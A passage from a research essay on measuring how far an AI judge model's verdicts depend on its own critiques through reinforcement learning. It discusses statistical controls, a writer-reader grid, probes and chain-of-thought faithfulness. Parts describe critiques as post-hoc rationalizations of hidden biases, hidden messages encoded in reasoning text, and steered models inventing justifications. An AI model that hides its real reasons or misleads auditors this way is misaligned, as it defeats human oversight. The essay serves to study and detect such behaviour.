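Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead describes repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the models at once and reduces to the paired test when there are only two. An experimenter could use it to test whether the judge's dependence on its critiques changed at all during the run, before looking for the step at which it changed.

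None of these errors includes the variation between training runs. Suppose dependence falls by 6, 10 and 14 points in three runs. The average is 10 points, but the 95% interval is about 0 to 20. Five runs with the same spread would narrow it to 5 to 15. If the claim is about verdict-only reward in general rather than one particular judge, adding comparisons cannot make up for having too few runs.

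### Checking the test itself

Kaplan borrows three checks from laboratory measurement, all of which would work for a judge model. In a null test, the experimenter measures the same checkpoint twice with fresh critiques, and the difference should be close to zero. If the two measurements differ by 4 points, a 5-point fall between checkpoints is weak evidence of a real change.

The second check uses changes of known strength. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful advice from none to all, and looked at how large that share had to be before the test detected a shift. To do the same with a judge, an experimenter could fine-tune copies of the starting judge on comparisons where 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the critiques argue for the wrong response while the label stays right. This would teach the copies to overrule their critiques to different degrees, and a good test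 should rank them in order of those percentages.

The last check, for curves that look flat, is to state how large a change could have gone undetected. For example, if the measured fall is 1 point with a standard error of 2 points, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.3. This rules out a fall of 5 points but not one of 3.

Kaplan also found that a single overall score would not have shown the effect of the harmful advice, because only some of the model's tendencies shifted. Experimenters should likewise report a judge's results separately for each kind of comparison. With 100 comparisons of one kind, the standard error of a share near one half is 5 percentage points, so an experimenter who cares about a particular kind needs more than 100.

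### The writer-reader grid

Giving a late judge critiques from an early checkpoint helps show whether it now relies less on critiques or writes less informative ones. The proposed writer-reader grid extends this check to the whole series by having each checkpoint read its own critiques and those of every other checkpoint.

For each comparison, every checkpoint writes one critique that favours A and one that favours B. A hint in the prompt can produce the critique that the judge would not normally write, as in the transplant test. Every checkpoint then reads both critiques, with the two responses still in view, and gives an immediate verdict after each. The score for one writer and one reader is

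swing = log-odds of A after the critique for A − log-odds of A after the critique for B

averaged over comparisons and orders. If the reader already leans towards A, the leaning raises both terms equally and cancels. Here is an invented example with two checkpoints:

| | Early checkpoint reads | Late checkpoint reads |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint's critiques | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Late checkpoint's critiques | 3.0 | 1.8 |

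An ordinary series would show only that the swing fell by 2.2, from 4.0 to 1.8. In the grid, replacing the early reader with the late one lowers the swing by 1.6 with the early critiques and by 1.2 with the late ones, an average of 1.4. Replacing the early writer with the late one lowers it by 1.0 for the early reader and 0.6 for the late reader, an average of 0.8. The two averages add up to the full 2.2, so in this example almost two thirds of the fall happened because the judge's verdicts became less responsive to critiques, and the rest because the critiques it writes now have less effect on verdicts.

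Averaging also cancels a bias towards familiar text, but only if the bias is equally strong at both checkpoints. A checkpoint may respond more strongly to critiques in its own style, as the model in Macar and colleagues' study did to its own sentences. Suppose training changed nothing except style, so that each checkpoint has a swing of 4.0 with its own critiques and 3.0 with the other's. Changing the reader from the early checkpoint to the late one then lowers the swing by 1.0 with the early critiques and raises it by 1.0 with the late ones, so the average change is correctly zero.

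Text written by one checkpoint may not be very unfamiliar to another from the same run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) fed reasoning written by a model after reinforcement learning into the same model from before it, and recorded where the earlier model would have chosen a different word. It concludes that reinforcement learning changed the model's reasoning only to a limited extent compared with fine-tuning on examples. An experimenter could run the same check on critiques, and trust the off-diagonal cells less where the checkpoint reading a critique assigns its text low probability.

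Experiments that give one model's reasoning to another suggest what else can go wrong. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found that one model's reasoning often leads other models to the same answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined why. They gave four weaker models increasingly long portions of three stronger models' reasoning and made them answer immediately. On competition mathematics, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came only after the text had stated the correct answer. On multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% came before that point, and the weaker models differed from one another even with no text, so their own knowledge mattered more.

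Since a judge's critique nearly always names a winner, the grid may measure little more than whether the verdict copies that name. The experimenter should fill in the grid again after removing the sentences that name a winner from the critiques.

Ability can also distort the writer axis. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that some models read reasoning that already stated the correct answer and still gave a different one, and it linked this to how compressed the reasoning was. If a late judge writes terse notes that only it can use, an early reader will get little from them, even though the late reader gets as much as before. The warning sign is a writer effect that is large for the early reader and small for the late one. The example shows a mild version of this, with an effect of 1.0 for the early reader and 0.6 for the late one.

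### Accuracy and confidence

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that a faithfulness score can track accuracy. They applied the simplest test of Lanham and colleagues, the share of answers that stay the same with and without written reasoning, to three families of open models. Some small models kept the same answer only because they always favoured a certain letter. To correct for this, they divided each model's score by how often the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but the uncorrected score was not (R² = 0.025). They conclude that how often answers change is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

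Part of that relationship is probably built into the correction. With four options, a model that recognizes the right answer without reasoning picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time, so dividing by that rate roughly quadruples its score. A model that always picks the same letter gets no increase. The correction would fail completely for a judge whose two responses always swap places, because a perfectly accurate judge would never repeat its letter and the correction would divide by zero. Averaging the log-odds for the same response over both orders removes the letter preference without this problem.

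A judge whose accuracy rises from 70% to 86% needs its critiques less often, so almost any score based on removing them will fall. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may have absorbed the information that their reasoning would otherwise supply. But they compared different models rather than following one through training, so the size of the effect in a single run remains unknown. A useful control is to train a copy of the judge to give verdicts without critiques, as Yu and colleagues did with their puzzle models. If the copy becomes just as accurate, the critiques were not needed for accuracy.

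Confidence needs its own control. Log-odds prevent probabilities near 1 from hiding a change, but training may multiply all of a judge's log-odds by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, the swing from critiques rises from 4.0 to 6.0 although nothing has happened to their relative influence. To detect this, the experimenter can exchange the contents of the two responses, leave the critique as it was, and measure how far the log-odds of A move. The critique's relative influence is then

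share = swing from critiques / (swing from critiques + swing from responses)

If the second swing rises from 2.0 to 3.0 at the same time, the share stays at two thirds. A fall in the share would mean the responses have gained influence relative to the critique, regardless of any change in confidence.

### Longer critiques and easier comparisons

Reinforcement learning can lengthen critiques by adding checks after the judge has reached a verdict, which lowers CIR even if the verdict depends on the critique as much as before. To avoid this, the experimenter can cut critiques at the same three points at every checkpoint, which are before the first sentence, before the first sentence that states a preference, and after the last sentence. When injecting errors, the experimenter can similarly falsify the deciding claim wherever it occurs. Another option is to compare only critiques of similar length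 from early and late checkpoints, though the late judge may write short critiques only for unusual comparisons.

A fixed set of comparisons also becomes easier for the judge as it improves. The invented figures below group the comparisons by whether each checkpoint is sure of its verdict before writing a critique.

| | First checkpoint: share of comparisons | First: verdicts that change | Last checkpoint: share of comparisons | Last: verdicts that change |
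|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure without a critique | 60% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Sure without a critique | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| All comparisons | 100% | 50% | 100% | 30% |

The overall share of verdicts that change falls from 50% to 30%, but the share within each group stays the same. The whole fall comes from comparisons that moved from the first group to the second. For an auditor the fall is real, since a typical verdict now depends less on its critique. But it would be wrong to conclude that training taught the judge to ignore its critiques, because the judge still uses them wherever it is unsure.

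By the end, only 100 comparisons remain in the unsure group, and many of them may be near-ties or have wrong labels. To solve this, the experimenter keeps harder comparisons in reserve and adds enough of them that the last checkpoint is unsure roughly as often as the first checkpoint was on the original set. The experimenter reports results for both sets, since the original set shows what happened to particular comparisons and the harder set shows how the judge behaves when it is still unsure.

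### Reading the curve

If a fall survives these controls and recurs across training runs, we can conclude that changing the critique changes the verdict less than it did earlier in training. More training of any kind might have the same effect, so attributing the fall to verdict-only reward requires a matched run with another reward, such as the run in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that also rewarded reasons. A fall also doesn't mean that the verdicts have become worse, since the direct route may be more accurate.

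When a curve is flat, its starting level matters as much as its slope. A judge that ignored its critiques before training has no dependence to lose, so its curve will stay flat near zero. A flat average can also hide opposite changes on different kinds of comparison, or a judge that relies less on its critiques while the critiques themselves become more informative. If none of these applies and the interval rules out any fall large enough to matter, the experimenter can reasonably conclude that verdict-only training left the dependence intact in that judge.

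A rising curve may be a good sign on hard comparisons, where perhaps the judge now works something out in writing that it cannot do directly, as seems to have happened on Yu and colleagues' hard mathematics problems. But the judge could also have become more likely to follow planted errors that it would once have corrected, in which case its accuracy after an injected error would fall more than before. It may also have learned to copy a winner named in the critique's last sentence, in which case removing that sentence would undo the rise.

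Most scores compare a verdict given with the critique to one given without it, and a change in either can move the curve. Kaplan found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning on behaved like a model trained on correct advice until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A judge could similarly acquire a bias, for example towards longer responses, and show it only when it has to answer without a critique. Its dependence score would then rise because the critiques were correcting the new bias. Plotting the two verdicts separately would reveal this.

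Kaplan also filled the reasoning with meaningless text, which hid roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though this estimate is uncertain. Lanham and colleagues saw no benefit from strings of dots, so the effect may depend on the model. A filler critique of normal length is easy to add at each checkpoint, and it separates the effect of having a critique from the effect of its content.

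### When either route is enough

Removing the critique reveals nothing if the responses alone would produce the same verdict. Suppose a late judge gives the following probabilities for the correct list in the sorting comparison:

| | Responses visible | Responses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Critique present | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Critique removed | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Removing both the critique and the responses leaves the judge guessing, but removing only the critique lowers the probability by 0.01, and removing only the responses lowers it by 0.02. Each therefore seems unimportant when removed alone, even though the judge needs at least one of them. Researchers who study the internals of language models call a similar problem self-repair, in which one component makes up for the loss of another.

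Transplanting a critique is more informative here because it makes the two routes disagree. If the judge chooses B after a transplanted critique that argues for B, it depends on the critique whenever the routes disagree, even though deleting its original critique would not have changed the verdict. Deletion and transplant can give opposite curves for the same series of checkpoints, so the experimenter needs both.

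### Biases that work through the critique

A verdict can depend entirely on the judge's critique even when the critique is a rationalization. Suppose a judge favours longer responses, and this bias leads it to write that the longer response is more thorough. If the verdict then follows from that sentence, every test in the series will show strong dependence, but none will show that length, which the judge never mentions, determined what it wrote.

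The experiments of Tapwal and colleagues address this problem by changing only the labels on two summaries. In most of them, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Without labels, five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters split their verdicts almost evenly. When the labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software, the judges chose the one attributed to the language model between 75% and 100% of the time.

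In another condition, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels, and 76% to 85% of verdicts changed. When the judges instead had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone, only 5% to 22% changed. The explanations also differed greatly between the unlabelled and labelled versions, even where the verdict stayed the same.

With the labels swapped, the judges still preferred the same summary 75% to 100% of the time, although it now carried the older software's label, so they were evidently not just following the labels. No condition showed the same labels twice, so some judges may have revised their verdicts simply because they received new information. With the fixed notes, the judges called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, which left few preferences to revise. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.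 They describe stability under such cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

The design is still the right complement to a dependence curve. At each checkpoint, the experimenter could show the judge pairs of equivalent responses, attach a cue to one response in each pair, and measure how far the verdict shifts. The experimenter could then insert the critique written with the cue into the same comparison without the cue, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their hints, to measure how much of the shift passes through the critique. If that share grows while the critiques never mention the cue, the verdicts may depend on the critiques as much as before, but the critiques would mislead an auditor about why one response won.

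A judge's verdict can depend on its critique even if the critique doesn't mention a cue. Zaman and Srivastava report that when a test of this kind flagged reasoning as unfaithful, other measures rated more than half of it faithful in some models. They also found that larger inference-time budgets made the reasoning mention the cue much more often. A judge might therefore disclose more cues during training simply because its critiques are getting longer.

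### Verdicts that can be read in advance

Probes seem to avoid the need for edited text. If a probe can predict the verdict before the critique begins, the critique looks post hoc. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied this idea to reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. A simple probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, scoring above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in all four combinations of model and test set.

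They then added a vector to the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in the models' reasoning mode, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. In their written reasoning, the models often invented grounds for the new decision. For example, when asked to play a song with only a volume control available, one model justified setting the volume to 100.

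A probe that appears to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes at the point just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but another identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. Probes could identify the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it.

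The same researchers found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next option to be mentioned, and it was readable before the text referred to any option. Model, task and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The researchers' causal tests did not settle whether the readable answer controlled the outcome. In one test, pushing the activations towards another answer changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model had to answer, so the method was not working.

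The two studies are compatible. Esakkiraja and colleagues read the activations before any reasoning, when the next word is seldom a candidate's name, so the objection about the next word mostly doesn't apply to their result. But their probe may have detected a property of the request that predicts the decision, such as whether any available tool fits it, rather than the decision itself. The steering experiment does not fully rule this out, because the researchers kept steering the activations while the model wrote, which could have changed the decision at the end instead of at the start.

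Both objections matter for judges. A critique often mentions "Response A" and "Response B", so a probe applied partway through it should be compared with one trained to predict the next letter. A probe applied before the critique might predict the verdict from which response is longer. Even a probe that passed both checks would show only that the judge leans one way in advance. The judge could still follow a critique that favored the other response, and only changing the critique can test that.

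### Dependence and faithfulness

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that an answer's dependence on written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that reasoning to reflect how the model reached the answer. It is not necessary because one internal process may produce both the answer and an accurate account of it, which is likely when the question is easy. For example, a judge that identifies 9.9 as larger than 9.11 before writing anything may then write this in its critique, and the sentence is a true report even if deleting it doesn't change the verdict.

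Dependence is not sufficient because the verdict may draw on the critique in a way that a reader cannot see. In the extreme case, the critique's wording carries a hidden message, and the judge follows that message instead of the stated argument. The paraphrase test is meant to detect this. The length bias above is a more ordinary example of reasoning that drives a verdict without explaining it.

The essay also uses a thought experiment to object to edited text in general. An experimenter takes control of someone's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. Anyone who says "French" is telling the truth, but fails the test because they contradicted the forced statement. A judge that overrules an injected error fails in the same way, so a falling injected-error curve may mean the judge has become more reliable.

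These arguments are good reasons not to treat a dependence score as a faithfulness score, but they are less reassuring about critiques that merely accompany a verdict. Such a critique may be accurate at the start of training, but a reward based only on the verdict does nothing to keep it accurate as the weights change. The essay does give a reason to expect verdicts to depend on critiques in hard comparisons. A model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps of computation before it writes the next word, so the result of any longer chain has to pass through the text. A judge that needs such a chain to find the better response cannot reach its verdict reliably without writing something down, although what it writes need not be an argument a reader could follow.
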